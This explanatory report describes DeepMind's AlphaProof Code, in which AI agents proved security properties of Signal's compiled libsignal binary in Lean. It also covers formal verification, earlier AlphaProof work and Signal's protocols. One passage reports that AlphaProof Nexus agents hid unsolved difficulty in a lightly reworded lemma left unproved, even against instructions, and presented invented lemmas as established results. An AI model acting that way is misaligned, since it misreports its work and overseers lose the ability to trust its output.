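# The AlphaProof Code agents and the Gemini model that verified Signal's encryption code

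## What Google DeepMind announced and the terms needed to follow it

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced AlphaProof Code, a framework in which AI agents write precise mathematical statements about software and then prove that the compiled software satisfies them. DeepMind first used the agents on libsignal, the code library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. That day it published a blog post, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026); a technical paper, *AlphaProof Code* by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), with six authors at Google DeepMind and three elsewhere in Google; and the proofs, written in the programming language Lean.

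The agents proved that libsignal's machine code has certain security properties in one-to-one chats, for example that someone who steals a key today cannot use it to read older messages. According to the post quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into mathematical statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs, about 6.5 million lines by the paper's count, and marked roughly one percent of the codebase for a person to recheck, while Lean checked the rest automatically.

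### Testing and formal verification

People trust most software because developers have tested it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Testing catches many mistakes, but it can't rule out mistakes on untried inputs, and nearly all inputs go untried. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A messaging protocol is even harder to test because its behaviour also depends on the order in which messages arrive and on what an attacker does in between.

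Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case the statement covers. School algebra uses the same approach to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. If we write the numbers as 2a and 2b, their sum is 2(a + b), which is even for any integers a and b, so we don't need to test individual pairs. A proof about a program likewise treats the input as an unknown and follows what the code does to it.

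Cryptographic code is an obvious candidate for this treatment. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that a single arithmetic error or missing bounds check can ruin an otherwise sound design, and that the heavily optimised code companies ship rarely resembles the clean algorithm in the standard. Even a reviewer who knows the standard well can miss the error. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a proof rules out every bug or attack that would violate the properties it covers. It doesn't rule out other failures, so a program proven to keep messages secret might still crash.

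Testing is therefore still useful even where proofs exist. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language suited to verification, under four kinds of automatic check. Machine-checked proof was the strongest because it covers all inputs. Next came tests with known answers, which are exact to the byte but cover only specific inputs, then trial runs against other people's implementations, and finally measurements of properties such as constant running time. The trial runs can expose a mistake that a proof would miss. If a programmer misreads a standard and writes the misreading into the statement to be proved, the proof will succeed, but the program will not work with other implementations.

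That statement is the specification, a precise account of what a program must do or guarantee. "Signal is secure" is too vague to be one. Somebody has to write down what the attacker can see and do, what the attacker must never learn, and under which conditions. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) compares this to writing the rulebook before the game, and notes that a flawless proof of a wrong specification is worthless. Only people can judge whether the specification is right, because it has to match what they wanted.

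### Lean, its kernel and a small theorem

Leo de Moura began Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research as a tool for checking software, according to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, and mathematicians later took it up for their own work. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a single file can hold a program, a statement about the program and a proof of the statement. Here is a complete example:

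```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_correct (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

The first line is the program, which takes a natural number n and returns n + n. The line that starts with `theorem` is the statement that `double` returns two times n for every natural number n. Everything after `by` is the proof. It replaces `double` with its definition, then calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to prove that n + n equals two times n.

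A person has to read the statement. If someone carelessly wrote that `double n` is at least as large as n, Lean would correctly accept a proof, because the statement is true. But the same is true of a function that triples its input or one that returns its input unchanged, so the theorem would establish very little about doubling. No software would flag the problem, because the mathematics is correct.

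Lean expands the two short instructions into a full chain of elementary steps. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules, and Lean rejects the theorem if any step fails, whether the cause is a bug in `omega` or a mistake by the author. A reader can therefore check that a proof is valid by running the kernel, without reading the proof or trusting whoever produced it. For this reason, Ganglani considers Lean a good choice when a company makes a security claim about its own work.

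Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, asked who was going to read six million lines of Lean, and compared that with a paperback of about 10,000 lines. At that length, the agents' proofs would fill about 650 paperbacks, but the kernel checks them. The specifications and machine descriptions that people must trust come to about 26,000 lines by the paper's count, or two and a half paperbacks. They are dense, but a team of experts can read them.

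Statements about real software look much like the one above, with more conditions. De Moura's *signal shot pre launch* includes a theorem about zlib, a widely used compression library. It states that for any data smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The theorem applies to a version of zlib that a general-purpose AI converted from C into Lean, and doesn't establish that the original C code behaves identically. The converted version passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence that the two match, but tests check only a sample of possible inputs.

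### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Software lets the model open files, run programs and see the results, which it uses to choose its next action. This repeats for many rounds without a person typing each request. A multi-agent framework is software that divides a job among several agents and collects their output. In AlphaProof Code, Chaudhuri and colleagues had one agent draft specifications under human guidance and a team of autonomous prover agents write the proofs.

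Language models make mistakes, and they can present a wrong argument as fluently as a right one. *The Prover Is the Judge* therefore treats the agent as an unreliable producer. The agent proposes code, and a checker determines whether it is correct. When a proof fails, the checker returns a precise error, often with an input that breaks the claim, so that the agent can try again. AlphaProof Code separates the same two roles, and a proof counts only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved.

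### Source code, binaries and libsignal

A protocol is a set of rules that two devices follow when they communicate, and an implementation is a program that carries out those rules. The Signal protocol has several implementations. Signal's own, libsignal, is the reference to which others can be compared. WhatsApp also uses the protocol, but DeepMind's proof concerns libsignal and establishes nothing new about WhatsApp's software (VPNLab, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, 2026).

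Programmers write an implementation as source code, which is text that people can read. libsignal's source code is mostly in the programming language Rust. A phone's processor cannot run source code directly, so a compiler, itself a large program, translates it into a binary, a long sequence of simple machine instructions such as "add these two numbers and keep the result here".

A proof can cover a protocol's design, its source code or its binary, and what it covers determines what a reader must still trust. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) notes that a secure design guarantees neither a bug-free implementation nor a binary that preserves the design's properties. For example, the theorem `double_correct` about the doubling function holds for every natural number in Lean, where natural numbers have no upper limit. But a register on a 64-bit processor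 holds only 64 binary digits. If a program doubles 2⁶³ there, the true answer needs a 65th digit, which the processor drops, so the result is zero. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't describe that processor's arithmetic. A proof about source code can take such limits into account, but it still assumes that the compiler translated everything faithfully. A proof about the binary doesn't need that assumption, but it has to reason about far more steps, which are also much harder to read.

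Before DeepMind, Nasrabadi (2025) had worked at this level, presenting CryptoBap in a doctoral thesis at Saarland University. CryptoBap is a framework for verifying security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations for two processor families. Translating a program into claims that can be proved in Lean has also been a bottleneck. The usual tool takes code and a specification and generates proof obligations, the individual mathematical claims that must all hold for the code to meet the specification. In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) acknowledged that this approach had not yet scaled in proof assistants.

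DeepMind's researchers compiled libsignal version 0.105.4 and spqr, a companion library, with the standard Rust compiler for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call and does not run by itself, so the researchers needed a program to prove theorems about. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes this program, the harness binary, as a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, puts the code under analysis at 560 kilobytes.

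### PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet

Before two people can exchange encrypted messages, their phones must establish a secret that only they hold, over a network that an attacker may be watching. PQXDH is Signal's handshake, the procedure that produces this shared secret at the start of a conversation. As the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) explains, it combines a conventional method with one designed to resist future quantum computers (PQ stands for "post-quantum"). The second method is meant to protect against an attacker who records encrypted traffic now and keeps it until a quantum computer can break the conventional method.

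After the handshake, the Triple Ratchet gives every message a new key. Like a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction, it lets a phone compute the next key from the present one but not the previous one. Once the phone has deleted a used key, a thief who takes the phone cannot rebuild it. The two phones also keep mixing new secrets into the sequence, which can shut out a thief who copied the keys earlier. Signal's older Double Ratchet did all this with conventional cryptography, and the Triple Ratchet adds a post-quantum part, SPQR. Apple's *iMessage with PQ3*, which describes Signal without SPQR, ranked it a level below iMessage because Signal's post-quantum protection covered only the handshake.

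### What DeepMind released

The post and the paper are free to read, and the paper is available as a web page and a PDF. The Lean code is in a public repository, google-deepmind/code-verification, on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Newzroom dot Africa's report, the release includes the formal specifications, the theorems and the machine-checked proofs, and anyone can replay the proofs on their own computer. The report's links, however, lead to two other DeepMind repositories, alphaproof-nexus-results and formal-conjectures.

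No description of the release lists the software that ran the agents, the instructions they received or a record of their failed attempts. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their "Lean development" is available. WIRED, in the passage that Schneier quotes, mentions the specification and the proof, and EconoTimes refers to verification materials. The paper does describe the agent framework in prose, with sections on writing specifications, the mathematical description of the machine code, producing proofs and accepting them. An outsider can therefore check the finished proof line by line with Lean's kernel and question the specifications, but cannot use the release to run the same agents on another program or to measure how much computation the proof took.

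## Earlier work: AlphaProof, AlphaProof Nexus and the verification of Signal

Before AlphaProof Code, DeepMind built AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus to prove mathematical theorems rather than to verify software. Researchers outside DeepMind had already proved a good deal about Signal by other methods, and a public project to verify its code in Lean was more than six months old when DeepMind announced its result.

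### AlphaProof

AlphaProof learned to find Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn a reward. In Lean the actions are tactics, instructions that each carry out a step of a proof, like `unfold double` in the earlier example. After every tactic, Lean lists the remaining goals, and the proof is complete when none are left. Lean can therefore check whether an attempt has succeeded without a person marking it.

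This kind of training needs many problems, but people have written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind used a Gemini-based system to translate about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, according to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the research paper on AlphaProof. AlphaProof can still practise on mistranslated problems.

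AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, in the silver-medal range, though *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that they took far longer than the contest allows human competitors. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. On hard problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants during the attempt, and some solutions took days. Nature published the research in November 2025. Its press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), presents Lean as an answer to the difficulty of checking reasoning that language models write in ordinary prose.

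### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026 Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, introduced AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for agents that try to prove open research problems. A general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the Lean code. The agent starts from a file that contains a theorem with a gap where the proof should be, like this:

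```lean
theorem double_correct (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts provisionally, and the agent has to produce a file without it. The user marks the parts of the file that the agent may edit. The agent can add definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems that help prove the main one), but it can't replace the theorem with an easier one. The user can also mark a value inside the statement for the agent to fill in, such as whether a conjecture is true or false.

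In the basic version, Gemini reasons about the problem in words and edits the file. Lean then tries to compile it, and if that fails, Gemini uses the error message to make the next edit. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the agent adds a comment about what it learned, and the next session starts from there. Several copies of the agent work independently.

Tsoukalas and colleagues built three more elaborate versions. In one, Gemini can call AlphaProof to fill particular gaps. Another keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, from which agents pick promising ones to develop. Lean can't determine which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The third version, called the "full-featured" agent, has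 both features.

One of the problems it solved is number 125 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It concerns two sets of whole numbers, those whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1 and those whose base-4 form does the same. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N becomes. In an example run, Gemini proposed that they do not and divided the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them in about ten minutes but failed on the last, which was essentially the whole theorem again. Gemini broke that part into three simpler lemmas, and a later call to AlphaProof filled every remaining gap in under three minutes.

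The full-featured agent attempted all 353 Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of Lean statements. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars of computing each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original question. The check mattered for Problem 125, which had originally asked about "density", a term with several mathematical meanings. The agent found a proof under one meaning, people then corrected the question to specify another, and the agent solved the corrected version too.

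In a second experiment, Gemini itself translated 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each Lean definition produced the first few terms of the right sequence. It then settled 44 of the conjectures, and people reviewed those statements by hand. Adamczewski (2026) notes in *OEIS Open* that the public repository contains 38 of the proofs.

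The failures are relevant to anyone who would trust such agents with software. On unsolved problems, the agent often moved the entire difficulty into one lemma, a lightly reworded copy of the theorem, and left that lemma as `sorry`. It did this even when told not to. In other attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found, it relied on invented lemmas that it described as established results. Lean still reported the gaps, so none of these attempts could pass as a finished proof.

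### The declining need for specialised training

Tsoukalas and colleagues used the nine solved Erdős problems to test which parts of the design had mattered. The basic agent, a general model with Lean's error messages but without AlphaProof or the shared pool, solved all nine. The full-featured agent cost two to five times less on two of them, including problem 125, but about twice as much on the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none, and neither did the basic agent when it ran on smaller Gemini models. The researchers had picked problems that the full-featured agent could solve, so the comparison doesn't show how the basic agent would have done on all 353.

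Later results are consistent with this. Adamczewski, at the research group Epoch AI, gave general models the same 492 OEIS conjectures with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per solved conjecture. On a subset of 100, neither a more complicated agent design nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers made a difference. Claude Opus 4.8 is about three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the simpler method.

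By November 2026, *Eureka* (2026) had reported that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, proved 850 of 866 program-verification tasks in Lean without training specific to those tasks. It also proved 670 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a collection drawn from a university mathematics competition. Across all eight benchmarks, the first recorded run proved 83.4 percent of the entries, and restarting from saved work raised that to 94.2 percent. Benchmark tasks are much smaller than libsignal, but a system for proving properties of programs no longer needed a model trained only for Lean.

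### How AlphaProof Code differs

AlphaProof Code also runs on a general model. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers and businesses on the day of the Signal announcement.

| | AlphaProof | AlphaProof Nexus | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Olympiad problems | Open problems in mathematics | Security properties of compiled software |
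| Model | A specialised prover | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.0 Flash to rank partial proofs in some versions | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Role of training | Reinforcement learning on about 80 million Lean statements | Uses an existing general model; AlphaProof is an optional tool | Uses an existing general model; the paper's abstract mentions no extra training |
| Who writes the statement | People, for the Olympiad; a Gemini-based system, for training | Formal Conjectures, for Erdős problems; Gemini, for the OEIS | An agent under human guidance, with human approval |
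| Published result | 3 of 6 Olympiad problems | 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures | About 6.5 million lines of proof about one program |

The results in the last row aren't comparable as scores. AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus each faced a list of separate problems and could fail on most of them without affecting the rest. The Signal work required proving a very large number of connected facts about one program, and a gap in the proof of any fact that the final theorem depends on would have left the theorem unproved.

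Tsoukalas and colleagues state that AlphaProof Nexus includes AlphaProof as an optional tool for filling gaps. In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues list the parts of the AlphaProof Code framework but don't mention AlphaProof or AlphaProof Nexus. Four of that paper's nine authors (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo, Kovsharov and Kohli) also worked on AlphaProof Nexus, where Kovsharov led the engineering, so it would be unsurprising if they had reused ideas or code. But the shared name isn't evidence that they did, and nothing in the abstract supports crediting AlphaProof's Olympiad training for the Signal proof.

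The names have already caused some confusion. Newzroom dot Africa's report links to two repositories, but both belong to the mathematical work, not to the Signal proof.

### Proofs about Signal before AlphaProof Code

Much of the earlier work concerned Signal's design. A researcher writes a compact model of the messages that two phones exchange, and a tool searches for ways an attacker could learn a secret or impersonate someone. Such tools commonly assume that encryption is perfect and that only someone with the right key can decrypt a message. Researchers used one of these tools, ProVerif, to prove secrecy, authentication and forward secrecy (old messages stay secret even if someone steals a key later) for PQXDH, both alone and combined with the Double Ratchet. For the combination, they also proved post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after someone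 steals a key.

Symbolic Software (2026) analysed Signal with a similar tool, Verifpal, in February 2026. Verifpal substitutes values that the attacker knows for values in the protocol and checks what the attacker could then do. Signal allows so many combinations of substitutions that Verifpal had never finished analysing it before. In one scenario, the attacker could replace both people's long-term identity keys, and all six tested properties failed, namely the confidentiality and authentication of each of three messages. This result is correct, because changing the message keys later can't help if each person starts with an impostor's key.

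A proof about a model applies to libsignal only if the code behaves as the model does, and some researchers had begun to prove properties of the code itself. Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, worked with Signal on SPQR, the post-quantum part of the Triple Ratchet, and described the work in October 2025. The proofs run automatically when Signal's engineers change the code, and they raise an error if a change breaks a condition the program relies on and might make it crash. The engineers could maintain and extend the proofs as part of their normal work. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the proofs covered only the core of the SPQR code, and verification of all of Signal's code was "still some distance away".

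Signal also depends on code written by others, including curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the Tor anonymity network uses too. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes a project to prove the library's operations correct using Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Such a proof would rule out arithmetic errors in the library, but a protocol could still use the correct arithmetic insecurely.

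### Signal Shot

Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, brought these lines of work together in a project called Signal Shot. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), they announced the project on 21 April 2026 and aimed to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes it as a challenge to the community, to which Cryspen intended to contribute tools and expertise.

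The Beneficial AI Foundation planned to begin with the protocols. Participants write abstract models of PQXDH, the Double Ratchet, SPQR and the attacker, and state the security properties they want to prove. To verify the code, they can use Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean so that people or AI systems can prove theorems about the translation. Anyone relying on such a proof must trust both the translation and the Rust compiler. DeepMind's proof is about the binary, so it doesn't depend on either, but it does depend on a correct description of what each ARM instruction does.

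Other Lean users were also working at the level of machine instructions. Lean's June 2026 slides included Kraken, a Lean model of x64, the instruction set of most desktop PCs. Its developers started it after a Lean hackathon with Google in December 2025.

AlphaProof Code built on Lean, and its subject was Signal's own code, including the spqr library. Its other connections to earlier work are less certain. Chaudhuri and colleagues don't name Signal Shot, Cryspen's proofs or the existing models of PQXDH as a starting point in their abstract. In a passage that Schneier quotes, WIRED said the DeepMind project took four weeks and called it "further independent validation" of Signal's cryptography, which suggests a separate effort. The people involved did know one another's work. According to Lean's slides, Kohli and Chaudhuri sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a computer-science library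 for Lean that is among Signal Shot's tools, though this doesn't mean that their proofs use the library.

### DeepMind's claim to be first

Chaudhuri and colleagues claim that nobody before them had taken a protocol implementation in wide use, left its code unmodified, and proved that this code provides the security the protocol promises. Each part of this claim excludes some earlier work. The ProVerif and Verifpal analyses give protocol-level guarantees, but about models rather than code. Cryspen's proofs concern code that Signal uses, but they address broken conditions and crashes, not whether an attacker can read a message. Microsoft has used Aeneas and Lean to prove that the code for algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure, computes what the specification requires. But an algorithm is only one component of a protocol, and a protocol can combine correct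 components insecurely.

CryptoBap, the machine-code framework that Nasrabadi presented, is the closest earlier work. It supports two processor families, one of which is ARMv8, the generation that introduced AArch64. DeepMind therefore wasn't the first to connect protocol security with machine code. Its claim to be first depends on libsignal being both widely used and unmodified, and one earlier proof about a program that meets both conditions would refute it.

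*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports a broader claim by DeepMind, that nobody had previously verified an implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol, with or without AI. This version is harder to defend because it omits the connection to protocol-level guarantees, which makes Cryspen's proofs about part of Signal's code a possible counterexample. DeepMind could answer that "implementation" means the whole program, but its own proof is also partial, since it covers one-to-one messaging and leaves out group chats.

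## What the agents were asked to prove

The meaning of DeepMind's proof depends on two inputs that readers have to trust. The specifications, which human experts approved, state what libsignal must guarantee. The AArch64 semantics describes what each 64-bit ARM machine instruction does. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the two inputs total about 26,000 lines and the proof about 6.5 million. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it can't check whether the inputs describe Signal's goals and a real processor correctly, because it has nothing outside Lean to compare them with.

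In outline, a security theorem about a binary states that when a processor runs that exact binary, no attacker of a certain kind can reach a certain goal, regardless of the order in which messages arrive. The specifications define the attacker and the goal, and the semantics defines what it means for the processor to run the binary.

### The four security properties

Analyses of messaging protocols usually assume that the attacker controls the network and can read, delay, drop, repeat or alter any message. The attacker can't look inside a phone unless the specification allows it, so its writer must decide which keys can leak and when. Chaudhuri and colleagues name four properties in their abstract: forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication and handshake secrecy.

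Forward secrecy protects messages from before a theft. Suppose Alice and Bob are chatting, and an attacker records their encrypted messages on Monday, then takes Bob's phone on Friday and copies its keys. Forward secrecy means that Friday's keys don't unlock Monday's messages. In a simplified ratchet, the phone computes each key from the one before:

k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), k₄ = H(k₃)

The function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a thief who finds k₃ can't recover k₁ if the phone has deleted it. The property covers only keys, so the thief can still read Monday's messages if they are in Bob's chat history.

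In this simplified ratchet, the thief can still compute later keys, because anyone with k₃ can compute k₄. Post-compromise security means that the conversation can become secure again after keys are stolen. Suppose a border guard copies the keys from Bob's phone and hands the phone back ten minutes later. When Alice's and Bob's phones next exchange a fresh secret s, they mix it in, so that k₄ = H(k₃, s), and the guard's copy of k₃ is no longer enough to compute k₄. Recovery isn't guaranteed, because a guard who uses the stolen keys to impersonate Bob during that exchange can supply a different s and stay in the conversation. 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) reports an example from DeepMind that combines both properties, in which messages stay protected before and after someone temporarily takes over a device. Messages sent during the takeover have no such protection.

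Authentication means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's phone sent it. It prevents an attacker from slipping a message such as "my account number has changed" into the conversation. But Bob's phone must start with Alice's real identity key, or authentication fails, as it did in Symbolic Software's Verifpal analysis. Antipov notes that Signal added an automatic check of identity keys in August 2026 and that DeepMind's proof doesn't cover that feature.

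Handshake secrecy means that only the two phones learn the secret that PQXDH produces at the start of a conversation. It excludes an attacker who records the handshake today and breaks it with a quantum computer in, say, 2040. In Signal's published design, the phones compute the secret roughly as follows:

secret = KDF(DH₁ ‖ DH₂ ‖ DH₃ ‖ SS)

KDF is a function that turns its input into a key, and ‖ joins values end to end. The three DH values come from conventional elliptic-curve exchanges, and SS comes from the post-quantum method. A quantum computer could recover the DH values from the recording, but the attacker still can't compute the secret without SS. But PQXDH relies on conventional keys to establish who is talking to whom, so someone who already had a quantum computer during the handshake could impersonate Alice or Bob. The guarantee therefore applies to an attacker who gets the quantum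 computer after the handshake.

### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers have two ways to make "the attacker can't learn the secret" precise, and DeepMind's agents used both.

A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. Messages are expressions rather than strings of bits, and the attacker can only combine them by fixed rules. If enc(m, k) is the message m encrypted with key k, one rule might let anyone who has both enc(m, k) and k obtain m. Suppose the attacker has recorded only enc(m, k₁) and enc(k₁, k₂). No rule applies, so m is safe. If k₂ then leaks, the attacker can use it to obtain k₁, and then use k₁ to obtain m. For a real protocol, the proof has to show that no sequence of steps lets the attacker obtain the secret, however long the sequence is and however many conversations it spans.

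This method is good at finding flaws in a protocol's logic, such as a message that an attacker can replay in the wrong conversation. But the attacker in the proof can use only the operations that someone wrote down as rules. For example, a simple cipher combines each message with a key by XOR, an operation on bits that undoes itself when repeated. If a program uses the same key for two messages, an attacker can XOR the two encrypted messages, which cancels the key and leaves a combination of the originals that is often easy to separate. A symbolic model without a rule for XOR would miss this attack, and the proof would still succeed.

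A computational proof uses real strings of bits, and the attacker may be any program that runs in a reasonable time. Such an attacker can always get lucky by guessing a key, so the theorem bounds the chance of success instead of ruling it out. Cryptographers often define confidentiality as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, say "Meet at 6" and "Meet at 9". A coin toss decides which one the phone encrypts, and the attacker has to name it. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so what matters is the advantage, the distance between the attacker's success rate and one half. A typical theorem has this form:

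advantage ≤ n × (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃)

Here n is the number of messages, and each ε is the best possible advantage against one cryptographic primitive, a building block such as the cipher or the key-derivation function. With made-up numbers, if n is 2²⁰ (about a million) and the three ε values add up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the advantage is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion. Any attacker who beat the bound could be used to build a program that breaks a primitive more often than its ε allows. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the ε values are small. Cryptographers believe they are because decades of attempts to break the primitives have failed, but nobody has proved it.

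According to EconoTimes, the computational proofs cover PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet. They address message confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against classical attackers (those without a quantum computer). The proof that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker is symbolic. Researchers usually model such an attacker in a symbolic proof by adding a rule that lets it compute the private key for any conventional public key, while still assuming that the post-quantum primitive is perfect.

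The proofs establish less protection against quantum computers than the term "post-quantum" might suggest. Signal added SPQR to the Double Ratchet, forming the Triple Ratchet, so that forward secrecy and post-compromise security would hold against quantum attackers. But according to EconoTimes, the theorems about those two properties cover only classical attackers. The theorem that does cover a quantum attacker gives no bound on the attacker's chance of success. Antipov also writes that part of the proof covers quantum attackers but that it doesn't fully establish post-quantum security.

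*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* counts ten theorems, including forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Chaudhuri and colleagues list only the four properties in their abstract and give no total. Both accounts can be correct, because researchers can prove one property separately for different parts of a protocol, or once symbolically and once computationally. The symbolic theorems probably cover more than handshake secrecy. EconoTimes reports that both old bugs DeepMind restored as a test violated symbolic theorems, and Antipov says one of them made the program save an unsafe session state.

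### Why the proof is about machine code

According to DeepMind in 日本時事新聞, most earlier protocol verification covered only the design, while real vulnerabilities often lie in the gap between the design and the code. Compilation creates a second gap, between the code programmers write and the instructions the processor runs.

One well-known compiler optimisation could defeat forward secrecy. A careful programmer overwrites a used key with zeros so that a thief can't find it. But compilers remove operations that don't affect a program's output, and that can include the overwriting, since nothing reads that memory again. A proof about the source code would show that the program erases the key, even though the key would still be in memory. Programmers can prevent this with special erasing functions that compilers must leave alone, but they have to remember to use them. A proof about the binary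 covers the instructions the compiler actually produced, but it would expose this fault only if the specification gives the thief a copy of the phone's whole memory, not just the saved session.

A reader of a proof about source code must therefore also trust the compiler. Microsoft's proofs for SymCrypt, which begin with the hash function SHA-3 and the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM, are about source code that is compiled afterwards. A proof about the binary covers the instructions the compiler produced, so it will fail if a compiler mistake breaks the property being proved. It can still succeed if the mistake is harmless, without anyone having to find it.

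The same reasoning appears in other work on machine code. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) is about running untrusted code safely inside a larger program. A company could require outsiders to write such code in a memory-safe language like Java or WebAssembly, but then a bug in that language's compiler or interpreter could let an attacker escape. The alternative is to inspect the finished ARM64 binary and run it only if it passes. The inspecting program then has to be correct, so the researchers set out to verify it.

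Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives another reason to work on binaries. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 are proving facts about programs for x86, the processor family in most PCs. Leip argues that a complete description of the machine is smaller than a complete description of a programming language, so people have less to check. The same description works for programs in any language, including code written directly in machine instructions for speed, which is common in cryptography.

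The drawback of binary-level proofs is that they need a realistic description of the machine. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues call it challenging to verify assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions, against such a description. Binary-level proofs are also narrower, because each applies to a single binary, while a theorem about source code applies to every binary that a correct compiler makes from it, for any processor. If Signal's engineers recompile the same source with a newer compiler, they may get different instructions, and someone then has to rerun the proof and repair any parts that fail.

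### What the AArch64 semantics describes

The state of an AArch64 processor includes 31 general registers that hold 64 binary digits each, a program counter that holds the address of the next instruction, a few one-digit flags and the contents of memory. The semantics is a mathematical function from one state to the next. For the instruction `ADD X0, X1, X2`, the function sets register X0 to (X1 + X2) mod 2⁶⁴, advances the program counter by four bytes and leaves everything else unchanged. "Mod 2⁶⁴" means the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, so any 65th digit of the sum is dropped.

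Suppose X1 holds 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, and X2 holds 2. The ordinary sum is 2⁶⁴ + 1, and the remainder is 1, so X0 becomes 1. The processor has added two positive numbers and got a result smaller than either of them. Lean can express both kinds of arithmetic:

```lean
theorem nat_grows (x y : Nat) : x ≤ x + y := by
  omega

theorem word_wraps :
    18446744073709551615#64 + 2#64 = 1#64 := by
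  decide
```

The first theorem states that adding one natural number to another never gives a smaller number than the original. In the second, `#64` marks a 64-bit machine word, the long number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and `decide` tells Lean to work out the answer. Both theorems are true. A proof about a binary has to use machine-word arithmetic, where a step that is obvious for natural numbers may be false.

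Attackers have exploited integer overflow for decades. For example, a program might hold 100 bytes of data and receive a request for some of them, with a starting position and a length. Before reading anything, it checks that position + length is at most 100. An attacker sends position 2⁶⁴ − 1 and length 2. The true sum is far above 100, but 64-bit addition wraps it around to 1, so the check passes and the program reads memory far outside the 100 bytes. Rust inserts its own checks at many such places, but its standard release settings let additions wrap around silently.

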